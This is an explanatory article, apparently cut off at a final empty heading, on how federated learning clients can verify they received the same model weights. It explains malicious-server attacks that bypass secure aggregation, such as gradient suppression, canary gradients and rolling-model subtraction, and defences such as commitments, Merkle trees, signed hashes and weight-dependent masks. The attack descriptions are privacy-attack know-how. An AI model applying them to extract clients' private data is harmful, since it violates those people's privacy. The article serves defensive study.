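# Verifying that federated learning clients receive the same model: weight commitments, public ledgers and hardware attestation

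## Federated learning, secure aggregation and trust in the server

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. A central server sends the current model to many clients, which may be phones or whole organisations such as hospitals. Each client trains the model briefly on its own private data and returns only an update, which is the change this training made. The server combines the updates into the next version of the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method and its name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phone keyboards and photo collections as their main examples. Google has since used it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple and Meta have built large systems of their own (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, *Federated Learning in Practice*, 2024).

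The raw data never reaches the server, but the server chooses who takes part, supplies the model and processes the results. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required". Part of that trust concerns the weights, the numbers that make up the model. A client has no ready way of knowing whether it received the same weights as everyone else, or where they came from. Proposed remedies include cryptographic commitments to the weights, public ledgers that record them, and statements signed by trusted hardware about how a server computed them.

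### One training round

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) breaks a typical round into five steps. The server selects a cohort of clients for the round; phones usually join only while they are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The cohort downloads the current weights and a training program. Each client runs the program on its local data. The server collects the updates in aggregate and may drop clients that respond too slowly. It then applies the aggregate to the model and starts the next round. On mobile devices, a cohort has roughly 50 to 5,000 clients, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

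In the simplest version, federated stochastic gradient descent (FedSGD), each client's update is a gradient. This is a list with one number per weight, showing how the model's error on the client's data would change if that weight rose slightly. The server moves the weights a small step against the average gradient:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Σₖ (nₖ / n) gₖ

Here wₜ stands for the weights in round t, gₖ for the gradient from client k, nₖ for the number of training examples that client holds, n for the total across the cohort and η for the step size. A client with 300 examples counts three times as much as one with 100. In federated averaging (FedAvg), each client instead takes several such steps locally, and the server averages the resulting weights. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

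The formula uses a single wₜ, so it assumes that every client computed its gradient on the same weights. But nothing in the message exchange makes the server send the same weights to every client.

### What a single update can reveal

Some keyboard models have at least one weight for each word in the vocabulary, and the gradient for that weight is non-zero only if the user typed the word. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, point out that anyone who sees such an update can read the recently typed words from its non-zero entries.

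The algebra for images is nearly as direct. One kind of artificial neuron multiplies each input value by a weight, adds a number called its bias, and passes the result on only if it is positive. For one training example x, the gradient for the neuron's weights is c·x and the gradient for its bias is the same c, so dividing the first by the second recovers x. If a two-pixel image has the values 0.2 and 0.9 and c is 0.5, the client returns 0.10 and 0.45 for the weights and 0.5 for the bias, and the division recovers both pixels.

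Clients normally train on a batch of examples whose gradients add together, so the division works only where a single example in the batch activates the neuron. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, get past this limit by recovering those examples first and subtracting their contributions from the gradient. Other examples are then the only remaining ones to activate a neuron, so they can be recovered in the same way, and the process repeats. A server that only observed one FedSGD round recovered 94 to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128. The network had only two layers, its weights were still at their random starting values, and the attack needs a particular kind of first layer.

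Larger modern networks seem much harder to attack. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, studied a different method, in which the attacker guesses an input, computes the gradient it would produce and adjusts the guess until the two gradients match. Most current image models resisted the attack in their usual configurations, even when the client trained on a single image. One current model, Swin-T, leaked with one image in the batch but not with two. An older network design also leaked, and the small networks common in medical imaging resemble the vulnerable set-ups. *SPEAR++* (2025), another paper on such attacks, says it is "poorly understood when such attacks pose a realistic threat".

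Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the weights each provider shared might allow the other to reconstruct private information, and the project did not continue.

How much an update leaks therefore depends heavily on the network and its weights, both of which the server supplies. Valadi and colleagues assume a server that does not tamper with the model. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also tested a server that adjusts the biases in the first layer before sending the model out, and it recovered more than 90% of the examples in batches of several hundred on many of their datasets. A client that cannot check whether its model has been tampered with cannot rely much on reassuring results for ordinary models.

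### Secure aggregation

The FedSGD formula uses only the sum of the clients' gradients, each multiplied by that client's number of examples, and the total number of examples, so the server does not need to see any single update. Secure aggregation protocols show the server such sums and nothing else about the individual contributions. In the keyboard case, the server would learn that someone in the cohort typed a given word, but not who.

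The usual technique is pairwise masking, which *A Survey on Federated Analytics* (2024) describes as the most lightweight and the easiest to implement. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the number cancels out when the server sums the updates. The arithmetic is modular, meaning that it wraps around at a fixed limit, as a clock does at twelve.

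Suppose clients A, B and C have updates 5, 7 and 9, and the arithmetic wraps at 100. A and B share the mask 20, A and C share 31, and B and C share 12.

| Client | Update | Masking | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 20 + 31 | 56 |
| B | 7 | − 20 + 12 = −1 | 99 |
| C | 9 | − 31 − 12 = −34 | 66 |

The server adds 56, 99 and 66 to get 221, then keeps the remainder after dividing by 100, which is 21, the same as 5 + 7 + 9. The server can't learn anything about A's update from the value 56 alone, because random masks make every value from 0 to 99 equally likely whatever the update was. A real update is a list of millions of numbers. The client scales them, rounds them to integers and masks each one in this way.

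Phones sometimes lose their connection. If C drops out before sending its value, the server holds only 56 and 99, which add to 55 instead of 12. The extra 43 is the sum of C's two masks, 31 and 12, which A and B could reveal so that the server can subtract them. But if C was only slow and its 66 arrives a moment later, the server can add 43 to get 109, which reduces to 9, C's update. A dishonest server could get the same result by falsely reporting that C had dropped out.

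Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, solved this with a second mask. Each client adds a further random value known only to itself. It splits the secrets behind both masks into shares and distributes them among the other clients, so that a set minimum number of them can rebuild either secret and any smaller group learns nothing. The other clients release their shares of the pairwise secret for a client that dropped out, or of the private secret for a client that stayed, and an honest client never releases both for the same client. The protocol adds fairly little communication. With 1,024 clients and updates of about a million 16-bit numbers, each client sends and receives 1.73 times as much data as it would need to send the bare update. Google has used a more efficient successor in production to train Gboard models.

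### Curious servers and malicious servers

Whether secure aggregation protects clients depends on how the server behaves. A semi-honest (or honest-but-curious) server follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. Daly and colleagues compare it to an intruder who can store and analyse everything that arrives at the server but cannot install new code there. A malicious server can deviate from the protocol in any way, including by altering or omitting messages, inventing clients, or giving different clients different information.

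The 2017 protocol has two versions, one for each kind of server. The version for malicious servers relies on digital signatures. A signer creates a signature with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. Clients must also know which public key belongs to whom, so they need a public-key directory, which lists each participant's identity next to its key. Bonawitz and colleagues describe theirs as a public bulletin board on which parties can register keys only for themselves.

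Without a directory, the server could impersonate every other member of the cohort to one chosen client, collect all the shares that client hands out, and unmask its update. The same Google team had accepted this weakness in their shorter paper a year earlier because they considered it practically unavoidable when users cannot authenticate one another. They suggested having an outside party audit the small piece of code that passes the keys along, or running that code on hardware that can attest to what it is running.

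A malicious server could also tell some clients that C had dropped out and others that C was still present, and so gather both kinds of share. To prevent this, the stronger version adds a round in which each client signs the list of surviving participants it received. The server forwards the signatures, and clients continue only if enough others have signed the same list.

This check covers the list of participants, but the protocol does not cover the model weights. Secure aggregation protects each client's update only after the client has computed it from weights the server sent. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) that a server can exploit this by sending different weights to different clients in the same round, even when the aggregation works perfectly.

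### Why clients cannot simply compare

As a precaution, clients could check with one another that they hold the same model. They can do this by comparing hashes instead of whole models. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. Daly and colleagues put the practical limit for training on phones at around 10 to 20 million weights, which take up 40 to 80 megabytes at four bytes each. A SHA-256 hash of those weights takes up 32 bytes. If two clients have equal hashes, they can safely conclude that they have equal weights.

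Getting the hash from one client to another is difficult because phones in a cohort generally cannot reach each other directly and have no built-in way of recognising each other. Avent and colleagues describe the arrangement as a star, with the server at the centre and every message passing through it. A server that sends A and B different weights can also give A a false report of B's hash. Signatures prevent that forgery if A has B's true public key, so clients again need a directory that the server does not control. Even then, the server picks the cohort and could fill it with Sybil clients (fake participants it controls), whose properly signed messages would confirm any hash it chose.

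The problem is milder when the clients are a few organisations. Such "cross-silo" projects typically have between 2 and 100 members with stable identities, so two hospitals, for example, can contact each other to compare the models they received. A phone, by contrast, may join a training task once and never return. Daly and colleagues wrote in 2024 that production systems "provide little in the way of verifiability of server-side computations".

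### Four questions about the weights

Assurance about the model a client has received could mean any of four things, and establishing one does not establish the others.

Verifying that every client in the cohort received the same weights shows only that the copies match. A server can still pass this test if it sends the same harmful model to every client.

A public record of the model weights, or of their hash, lets people outside the cohort see what the server announced and examine it later. It does not show what any particular phone downloaded unless that phone compares its own copy with the entry.

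A server can make up weights, publish them and send the same copy to every client. Matching copies and public ledger entries therefore don't show that the server computed the weights from the agreed starting point, using the agreed code and the updates that clients actually sent.

A server could pass off outdated weights as new by sending the whole cohort a model that was correctly computed and publicly recorded in an earlier round. A phone taking part for the first time has no earlier round of its own to compare it with.

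## How sending different weights to different clients exposes their data

Model inconsistency occurs when a server sends different weights to different clients in the same round. Each client's copy looks like the current shared model. In a paper at the 2022 ACM CCS security conference, Pasquini and colleagues named the problem and used it to extract one client's update from a securely aggregated sum.

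They assumed the same kind of malicious server as Bonawitz and colleagues did in 2017, and replaced the aggregation protocol with an idealised one that reveals only the sum. Clients can authenticate one another's keys, and the server needs no fake clients. The attacks work even with the idealised protocol, so a more secure way of computing the same sum would not stop them.

### Why secure aggregation does not help

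Write w⁽ᵏ⁾ for the weights that the server sends to client k in a given round, dₖ for that client's private data and T for the training program. The client's update and the sum that the server receives are then:

uₖ = T(w⁽ᵏ⁾, dₖ)

S = Σₖ T(w⁽ᵏ⁾, dₖ)

The guarantee of secure aggregation assumes that the adversary cannot influence honest clients' inputs. In federated learning, however, each input is an update that the client computes from weights sent by the server. The server can choose different weights for each client, so it has some control over every input to the sum, including those of honest clients.

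The server does not know dₖ, so it cannot make a client return an arbitrary update. But it can choose weights that make part or all of the update zero regardless of the data, which is enough for the attacks.

None of this contradicts the security proofs for the 2017 protocol. Pasquini and colleagues blame the way aggregation and training were combined. They conclude that secure aggregation adds no protection against a malicious server, though it still works against a semi-honest one.

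In an honest sum, each client's update is mixed with the others, and anything the server recovers could have come from anyone in the cohort. Clients lose both protections when the server isolates a single update, because it can then study that update alone and knows whose it is. If clients add noise to their updates, it may obscure the contents, but the server still knows the source.

### Gradient suppression

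In the simpler of the two attacks, the server sends the real model to one target client and sends the other clients altered weights that make their gradients zero.

Zero gradients also arise in ordinary training. The neurons described earlier pass on a result only if it is positive. If a neuron passes on nothing for every example in a batch, the gradient for its weights is zero. Some neurons get stuck in this state by accident, but a malicious server can deliberately cause this state throughout the network.

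Suppose clients A, B, C and D have updates 5, 7, 9 and 4, and the server wants to learn D's.

| Client | Update if all receive the real model | Update if only D receives it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 |
| Sum shown to the server | 25 | 4 |

The masks work as intended in both cases, so the server cannot read any client's masked message. In the second case, however, the sum is D's update, so the server learns it anyway. Adding clients normally makes an individual contribution harder to pick out, but here a thousand more clients would each add zero, and the sum would still be 4.

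The attack also works with federated averaging, where clients return trained weights instead of gradients. A client whose gradient is always zero returns its weights unchanged. If A, B and C each received a weight of 10, they each return 10. If D returns 14, the sum is 44, and the server subtracts 30 to recover D's weight.

The only part of the update that the server may be unable to suppress is the gradient for the last layer's biases. These are a tiny share of the network's weights and biases, and Pasquini and colleagues found that ignoring them did not impair the reconstruction of images.

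Each attack takes one round and exposes one client, so exposing all n clients in a fixed cohort takes n attack rounds. The server can run honest rounds in between so that training continues. It can pick its target at random or look for a particular client, for example by its network address.

The server can also isolate one client's contribution when the others' are nonzero. *Flamingo* (2023), a paper on a faster secure aggregation protocol, describes a three-client version of the attack. The server chooses the first two clients' models so that the resulting weights cancel when added, leaving only the third client's contribution in the sum.

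Gradient suppression gives the server an update, but the server must still recover data from it. Pasquini and colleagues used an existing gradient inversion method to do this for images. Valadi and colleagues found that most current image models resist gradient inversion, and this resistance would apply here too if the target has the honest model. The server can instead send weights to the target that make data easier to recover from its update.

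### The canary-gradient attack

The second attack reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question about the target's data, such as whether its training batch contains a certain photograph. Learning that a particular record was used in training is called membership inference, and it can be harmful in itself. For example, if a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

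The server prepares two versions of the model, which differ in how they treat a tiny group of parameters. In the target's version, the gradient for these parameters is non-zero only if the batch contains the photograph. In everyone else's version, it is always zero. The rest of the sum mixes all the clients' updates as usual, but only the target can contribute at these positions, so a non-zero value there means that the target's batch contained the photograph.

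If the server sent the target's version of the model to the whole cohort, it would learn only that some client had the photograph. Sending the other clients different weights lets it tell whether the target had it.

Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet20, a small image-recognition network, using two of its roughly 270,000 parameters to carry the signal. In the version for the other clients, the server changes only those two parameters. In the target's version, it also retrains earlier layers so that the signal responds to the chosen image. This retraining requires other images of a broadly similar kind as negative examples, but they need not be the clients' own.

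The experiments used three standard image collections, CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet. One served as the clients' private data and another as the server's examples, which gave six pairings. For each pairing, the researchers chose 50 target images and went through the private training data batch by batch. They checked that the signal was absent from the original batch, then inserted the target image and checked that the signal appeared.

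The signal appeared every time the image was present, so all the errors were false alarms, usually set off by images that resembled the target. Overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and stayed above 96% in the worst configuration.

These figures give equal weight to batches with and without the image. Since the attack never missed an image that was there, 99% accuracy implies false alarms on about 2% of the batches without it, and 96% would imply 8%. If a server tested 1,000 clients and only one had the image, a 2% rate would produce about 20 false alarms along with the one correct detection. The attack is therefore more useful for testing a client the server already suspects than for searching a large population. The server can still learn from a false alarm that the client holds something similar.

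The same method could detect other properties if the server trained the signal to respond to them. Pasquini and colleagues give the example of red cars. A server could also place several signals in one model, or assign different positions to different clients and test them all in the same round.

### Who could notice

Under gradient suppression, every client except the target computes a gradient that is zero almost everywhere. This hardly ever happens in normal training, so a simple check in the client software would catch it. If those clients then refused to take part in aggregation, too few would remain for the server to remove the masks. Pasquini and colleagues compare the weakness to a program's failure to validate its input.

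The target, however, cannot detect the attack from its own device, because it holds the real model and computes a normal gradient. The evidence is on other clients' devices, which it cannot contact, so its privacy depends on their software detecting the problem and stopping in time.

Non-target clients have much less evidence of tampering in the canary-gradient attack. Their models work almost normally, and the attack forces only two entries in their gradients to zero. Honest gradients also contain many zeros, and in a ResNet that Pasquini and colleagues trained on CIFAR10, the share of zeros grew as the model improved. The target receives altered weights this time, but the server can train the signal into the model alongside its normal task, so performance need not suffer much.

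*Hear No Evil* (2025) is more optimistic about detection. It proposes that each client run statistical tests on the weights before training, and argues that with these tests, malicious gradient leakage attacks "do not constitute a serious threat" to practical systems. Such tests could protect a client that receives suspicious weights, but they cannot reveal gradient suppression to its target, because the target's own weights are genuine. The target would need to know what weights other clients received to discover the attack.

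### Reading many clients at once

Gradient suppression isolates one client's gradient by making the other clients return zeros. *LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps the clients' contributions separate within the sum. The server customises each client's model so that the informative part of that client's gradient falls in different positions from the other clients'. If client A returns (5, 0) and client B returns (0, 7), the sum is (5, 7) and the server can read both values.

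With 100 clients holding 64 CIFAR-100 images each, the LOKI attack recovered 5,290 of the 6,400 images (82.66%) from a single round of federated averaging. Across three image datasets, it recovered 76 to 86% of the images, whereas earlier methods recovered less than 1% under the same conditions. The position of each image's gradient also showed which client the image came from.

The separation is incomplete because the bias gradients of different clients still add together. The server therefore cannot recover a client's input by dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient. LOKI instead estimates the scale from the known range of pixel values, so a recovered image can come out too bright or too dark.

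LOKI also requires the server to insert extra layers at the front of the model, whereas the attacks by Pasquini and colleagues can leave the network's design unchanged. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the extra layers would add roughly 80 million parameters for 100 clients with 64 small colour images each, at least four times the practical limit that Daly and colleagues give for phones. A client that knew what the network should look like would also notice the additional layers. LOKI is therefore more worrying for powerful clients that run whatever model the server supplies.

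Much of what a server gains by sending clients different weights is the ability to link an image to its owner. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) presents another attack in which a malicious server manipulates the model's weights. Under secure aggregation, the server could recover all the data given enough rounds, but could not necessarily tell which client each item came from.

### When clients hold different models by design

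Unequal weights are a sign of cheating in the attacks described so far, but some federations use them for legitimate reasons. A cheap sensor may lack the memory to train the full model, so the server sends it only part of the model, while a powerful machine trains all of it. For each weight, the server combines updates only from the clients that hold it.

Haldankar, Riasi and colleagues studied this arrangement in *Breaking Privacy in Model-Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024). Their "rolling model" attack applies when the server changes the part of the model each client trains from round to round. Suppose A and B train a weight in one round, and the server receives the sum of their updates, 5 + 7 = 12. In the next round C also trains it, and the sum is 5 + 7 + 9 = 21. The difference is C's update, 9.

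The subtraction works only if A and B return the same updates both times, so the server must send them the same weights twice and they must train on the same data. In the basic version of the attack, all the clients can hold identical values for the parts they share, so comparing those parts would not reveal the attack. A client could notice that its weights had not changed since the previous round, but the server can add noise to disguise this.

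The researchers tested the attack with three clients, each holding up to 20 images from MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and a network with one hidden layer. They measured success by the correlation between original and recovered images, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation for the best reconstruction in each trial averaged above 0.78 over 30 trials, and the best reconstructions overall were almost perfect. When the target held at most 10 images, the attack fully recovered about half of them on average. With 30% noise on MNIST, the average fell only slightly below 0.8, but no image met the researchers' threshold for full recovery.

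Their "convergence rate" attack applies when each client keeps the same part of the model throughout training. The server waits until the more powerful clients have almost finished learning and their updates are close to zero. It then sends malicious weights to a middle group of clients. Weaker clients lack some of these weights, so the sum for those weights contains little except the middle group's updates. In a test with five clients, only one of which was in the target group, the best reconstructions had an average correlation of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. With a larger target group, the server would get only the group's total and would still have to separate the individual updates.

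Haldankar and colleagues expect the rolling model attack to be just as accurate with more clients. The algebra supports this if the same clients return in the next round with the same data. Phones often don't, but a small federation of hospitals or fixed sensors is much more likely to meet this condition.

Saving bandwidth can also leave clients with different models. One common technique, sparsification, drops part of each gradient before transmission. According to *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024), this can make the clients' models inconsistent and so let an attacker bypass secure aggregation.

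### Work from 2025 and 2026

The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) lists model inconsistency as a separate class of privacy attack and recommends verifying that clients hold consistent models. Some protocol designers have begun to include such checks. In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), for example, a client stops training if the authentication codes it receives for the model do not match.

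A simple equality check assumes that an honest server sends every client the same weights, which is becoming less true for large language models. Training all of a model's weights takes a lot of computing power, so federations often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. A setting called the rank determines how many weights are added, and weaker devices may use a lower rank. *FedRCA* (2026), a paper on training methods, notes that with mixed ranks "clients see different effective models at the start of the round". The hashes of these models would differ even if the server were honest.

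Clients might still be able to compare the parts of the model they have in common. In the set-up that *Align Before Aggregation* (2026) describes, a lower-rank client receives the first part of the same ordered set of components that a higher-rank client receives, so the two could check that part. Comparison is harder in other designs. Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues (2025), in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, point to personalised federated learning, where the server tailors models to clients, and to asynchronous training, where clients start at different times from different versions.

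They propose changing the aggregation so that clients do not have to inspect the model. The server would see an entry in the sum only if at least a threshold number of clients contributed a non-zero value to it. Under gradient suppression only the target's values are non-zero, so the server would learn none of them. With 256 clients and updates of five million numbers, the change added 7.6 seconds of computation per round when it covered a tenth of the update. It had almost no effect on accuracy when clients held similar data. When each client held only two of the ten kinds of image, a high threshold lowered final accuracy by up to five percentage points.

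The threshold is based on the number of non-zero contributions, so it would not catch the version of the attack in *Flamingo*, where the other clients' values are non-zero but cancel out. It doesn't stop the canary-gradient attack either. The server counts contributions by collecting a list of the non-zero positions in each client's update, in the layers the protocol protects. That list shows whether a particular position is non-zero, which is what a canary gradient is meant to reveal. Suimon and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not prevent this kind of inference and leave the problem to future work.

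## Committing to weights and checking that clients agree

Most of the attacks described so far fail if the server cannot combine updates from clients that hold different weights. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that federated learning systems should prevent model inconsistency this way, and they outline two methods. In practice, clients would compare a short value that represents the whole model.

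### Binding and hiding

A commitment is a short value that fixes a longer piece of data. The server computes it from the weights and shares it, and anyone who has the weights can later check that they match it. A commitment is binding if nobody can feasibly find two different sets of weights that match the same value. It is hiding if someone without the weights can learn nothing about them from the value.

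A SHA-256 hash is binding but only partly hiding. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights, but anyone with a candidate model can hash it and see whether the values match. To prevent this, the server can hash the weights w together with a random 32-byte value r:

c = H(r, w)

The server publishes c and gives r and w only to the people who are entitled to check it.

In ordinary federated learning every client receives the weights, so clients comparing their copies need only the binding property. Hiding matters when outsiders can see the commitment but should not learn about the model. With plain hashes, a competitor holding a leaked file could confirm that it was the company's current model, and anyone who saw two equal hashes could tell that a round had changed nothing. The random value r prevents both if the server picks a new one for each round. The server must also send the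 same r to the whole cohort, or commitments to identical weights will not match.

### What to hash besides the weights

A client's update depends on the training program as well as the weights, so a server can cheat by changing only the program. In federated averaging, for example, it could send every client the same weights but tell all except the target to use a step size of zero. Those clients would return their weights unchanged, which exposes the weights the target returns, just as gradient suppression does. Clients that compared only the weights they received would not detect this.

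The hash therefore needs to cover everything that affects how a client uses the numbers, along with the task and round they belong to.

| Item | What can go wrong if the hash leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Architecture | The same 12 numbers can fill a layer with three inputs and four outputs, or one with four inputs and three outputs. |
| Number format | The bits 0011111110000000 mean 1 in the bfloat16 format and 1.875 in standard half precision. |
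| Byte order | A device that reads those two bytes in the opposite order gets a tiny negative number in bfloat16. |
| Training instructions | The server can give some clients a step size of zero. |
| Task name | The server can present a client's signature on one task's model as if it belonged to another task. |
| Round number | The server can reuse a signature from an earlier round. |

Leaving out the round number also causes problems elsewhere in secure aggregation. In *Flamingo*, a small group of clients called decryptors helps the server remove the masks. Like clients in the 2017 protocol, they must never reveal both the pairwise masks and the private mask for the same message. Without round numbers, a server could get the pairwise masks for a round 5 message during round 5, then ask for its private mask in round 6 as if the message were new. Clients therefore attach the round number to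 the encrypted secrets they send, and the decryptors sign the round number along with the list of dropouts.

The fields also need fixed lengths or separators, because otherwise task 1 in round 12 and task 11 in round 2 would both begin with the digits 112. Since devices may store numbers differently, clients should hash the file they receive before converting it to their own format.

### Merkle trees

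Checking a plain hash requires the complete file. A Merkle tree lets people check one block of a file at a time.

A model with 100 million 16-bit weights takes up 200 MB, which is too large for training on phones but manageable for hospitals. The server cuts the file into 200 blocks of 1 MB and hashes each one. These 200 hashes are the leaves of the tree. The server adds dummy values to bring the list to 256, so that it can be paired evenly at every step. It then hashes the leaves in pairs to get 128 hashes, hashes those in pairs to get 64, and so on. After eight steps, a single 32-byte hash remains, called the root.

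The root commits the server to the whole file, because changing any weight changes the hash of its block and every hash above it. The server can also commit to the architecture, training instructions and other details by hashing them together with the root.

A client that has the root and receives block 1 can hash the block itself, but it needs the hash of block 2 to compute the next hash up. The server supplies that hash, along with the combined hashes for blocks 3–4, 5–8, 9–16, 17–32, 33–64, 65–128 and 129–256. These eight hashes take up 256 bytes and let the client compute the root and compare it with the one it holds. To pass off an altered block, the server would have to find other hashes that lead to the same root, which is infeasible.

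A client that downloads the full model can build the tree itself and does not need these proofs. They are useful when weaker devices train only part of the model. Clients with different parts can check their blocks against the same root, as long as each part consists of whole blocks. However, the tree does not show that the server gave each client the right part, so it would not stop the rolling model attack.

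A tree also helps locate a discrepancy. If two hospitals find that their roots differ, they can compare the two hashes one level down, follow a branch that differs, and reach an altered block in eight steps.

### Why a hash is not enough

A server can send client A one set of weights with its hash, and client B another set with a different hash. Each client hashes its copy and gets the hash it was sent. The commitments are binding, so the server cannot later claim that it sent A different weights under the same hash, but A does not know what hash B received.

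Clients need to compare hashes in a way that the server cannot manipulate. They can do this through a public ledger, among themselves, or with the help of additional servers.

### Exchanging signed hashes

Pasquini and colleagues propose, among other methods, that every client send its weights, or their hash, to all the others and stop if any two differ. The server carries these messages and could replace them, so each client signs its own and verifies the signatures on the rest. A server that gave two clients different weights would then have to forge a signature to keep them from seeing the difference.

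The messages are small. In a cohort of 1,000, each client would receive 999 hashes of 32 bytes and 999 signatures of typically 64 bytes, or about 96 kilobytes in total. Adding a round of communication is a more serious problem, because phones have to stay connected while the server waits for the slower ones. According to *Flamingo*, protocols with many steps tend to filter out weak devices, which biases the model towards data from powerful phones with stable connections.

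Clients can sometimes exchange hashes in the same messages they use to set up keys for secure aggregation. If they already share keys from an earlier round, they can skip the key set-up, but then they need a separate round to exchange hashes.

Some phones will drop out before sending a signature, so clients have to decide how many signatures are enough. If less than half the cohort is enough, the server can send each half a different model and tell it that the other half has disconnected. Requiring a majority would prevent this if all clients were honest, because any two majorities share at least one member and an honest client signs only one hash. But a client that the server controls can sign both. If the server controls 20 clients out of 100, it can split the 80 honest ones into two groups of 40 and show each group 60 matching signatures. To prevent this, clients would have to require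 at least 61.

This method lets clients find out when something is wrong. If the server also has to sign the hash it sends to each client, two different signed hashes for the same task and round are proof that it cheated.

### Masks that cancel only when weights match

Pasquini and colleagues' other method, conditional secure aggregation, needs no extra round. The server obtains the sum only if all the clients hold the same weights. Pasquini and colleagues consider general-purpose protocols for computing on private inputs too inefficient to enforce this condition in practice, so they instead change how clients generate their masks.

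In ordinary pairwise masking, clients i and j share a secret sᵢⱼ and expand it into a mask. In the modified version, client i computes the mask as

F(sᵢⱼ, Θᵢ)

where Θᵢ stands for the weights that client i received and F is a pseudorandom function. The same secret and weights always produce the same mask, but the masks look random to anyone who does not know the secret. Client j computes F(sᵢⱼ, Θⱼ). If both have the same weights, one adds a mask and the other subtracts the same mask, as before. If their weights differ at all, they compute unrelated masks, which do not cancel.

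In the earlier example, clients A, B and C had updates 5, 7 and 9, and the arithmetic wrapped at 100. A and B shared the mask 20, A and C shared 31, and B and C shared 12. Suppose the server sends different weights to C. A and B still compute 31 and 12 for the masks they share with C, but C computes 44 and 58. C's update would probably change too, but we keep it at 9 to isolate the effect of the masks.

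| Client | Update | Masking | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 20 + 31 | 56 |
| B | 7 | − 20 + 12 = −1 | 99 |
| C | 9 | − 44 − 58 = −93 | 7 |

The three values add to 162, which reduces to 62 instead of the correct total of 21. The server cannot correct the error because it does not know the masks. Because the masks are random, the server also learns nothing about the updates from the 62.

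In a real update, each of the millions of numbers has its own mask, and changing a single weight in the model changes every mask. Altering just two parameters, as the canary-gradient attack does, would therefore spoil the whole sum.

*Flamingo* uses the same idea with a hash in place of the full weights. Each pair of clients has a long-term secret, from which it derives a new seed hᵢⱼ,ₜ for round t. The clients append the hash of the model M that they received and expand the result into a mask:

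PRG(hᵢⱼ,ₜ ‖ Hash(M))

PRG is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed into a long sequence that looks random. The symbol ‖ joins two strings. The clients send no additional messages. To prevent the server from cheating with step sizes, the clients would have to hash the training instructions as well as the model.

The masks protect clients by leaving an attacking server with a useless sum, but they don't alert the clients, who may take part again in the next round. Even without an attack, one phone's corrupted download ruins the sum and wastes the whole cohort's work unless the phone detects the problem first, for example by checking its copy against a hash from the server.

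The method is also unsuitable for asynchronous training, where clients hold different versions of the model by design. Solving model inconsistency efficiently in that setting is an open problem, according to Pasquini and colleagues.

### What a successful sum proves

If the masks cancel, the honest clients counted in that sum had the same weights. The check doesn't cover clients in other sums, so a server could train one cohort on one model and the next cohort on another, and both sums would still come out correctly. A client that takes part in two successive rounds also can't tell from the masks whether the later model followed from the earlier one.

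A single round can produce more than one sum. To save work, many newer protocols have each client share masks with only some of the others. *Flamingo* examines one such protocol, published by Bell and colleagues in 2020. With 5,000 clients, of which a fifth drop out and a fifth are dishonest, a malicious server can learn separate sums for two groups. Even if clients added weight-dependent masks to that protocol, the server could give each group a different model, because the masks within each group would still match.

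*Flamingo* prevents this by requiring that shared masks link all the clients in the sum, directly or through other clients. These links also extend the comparison of weights across the cohort. If A's weights match B's and B's match C's, then A's match C's, even though A and C share no mask. Some clients may be dishonest, so *Flamingo* chooses the links at random and makes them numerous enough that the honest clients will almost certainly remain connected without the dishonest ones.

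### When the server reports dropouts

Pasquini and colleagues describe the basic form of their method assuming that no clients drop out, but say that it also works in protocols that allow dropouts. In those protocols, the server can exclude a client from the sum by reporting that the client dropped out.

Suppose the server sends C different weights and then reports C missing. The other clients release their shares of C's pairwise secret, as they would for a real dropout. The server knows which weights it sent to A and B, so it can compute the masks they used with C and subtract them. This leaves 12, the correct sum of A's and B's updates.

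The round has succeeded even though C had a different model. C's private mask still hides its update. But the success shows only that the clients in the final sum had the same weights, not that every client the server selected did. A and B have to rely on the protocol to establish which clients were in the sum.

The danger would be much greater if the server could report nearly every client missing. If it excluded A and B, the sum would contain only C's update, regardless of what weights the others had. Secure aggregation protocols therefore require a minimum number of surviving clients. In *Flamingo*, each decryptor signs the list of online and offline clients it received from the server and exchanges it with the other decryptors. A decryptor continues only if it receives valid signed lists from at least two-thirds of the group. It also checks that enough clients are online and that each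 has enough online neighbours.

The number of neighbours each client needs depends on how many clients are dishonest, because a dishonest neighbour can tell the server the mask it shares with that client. If a fifth of all clients are dishonest, the chance that 18 randomly chosen neighbours are all dishonest is less than one in a trillion. This calculation doesn't hold if the server can freely add fake clients.

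### Comparing through several servers

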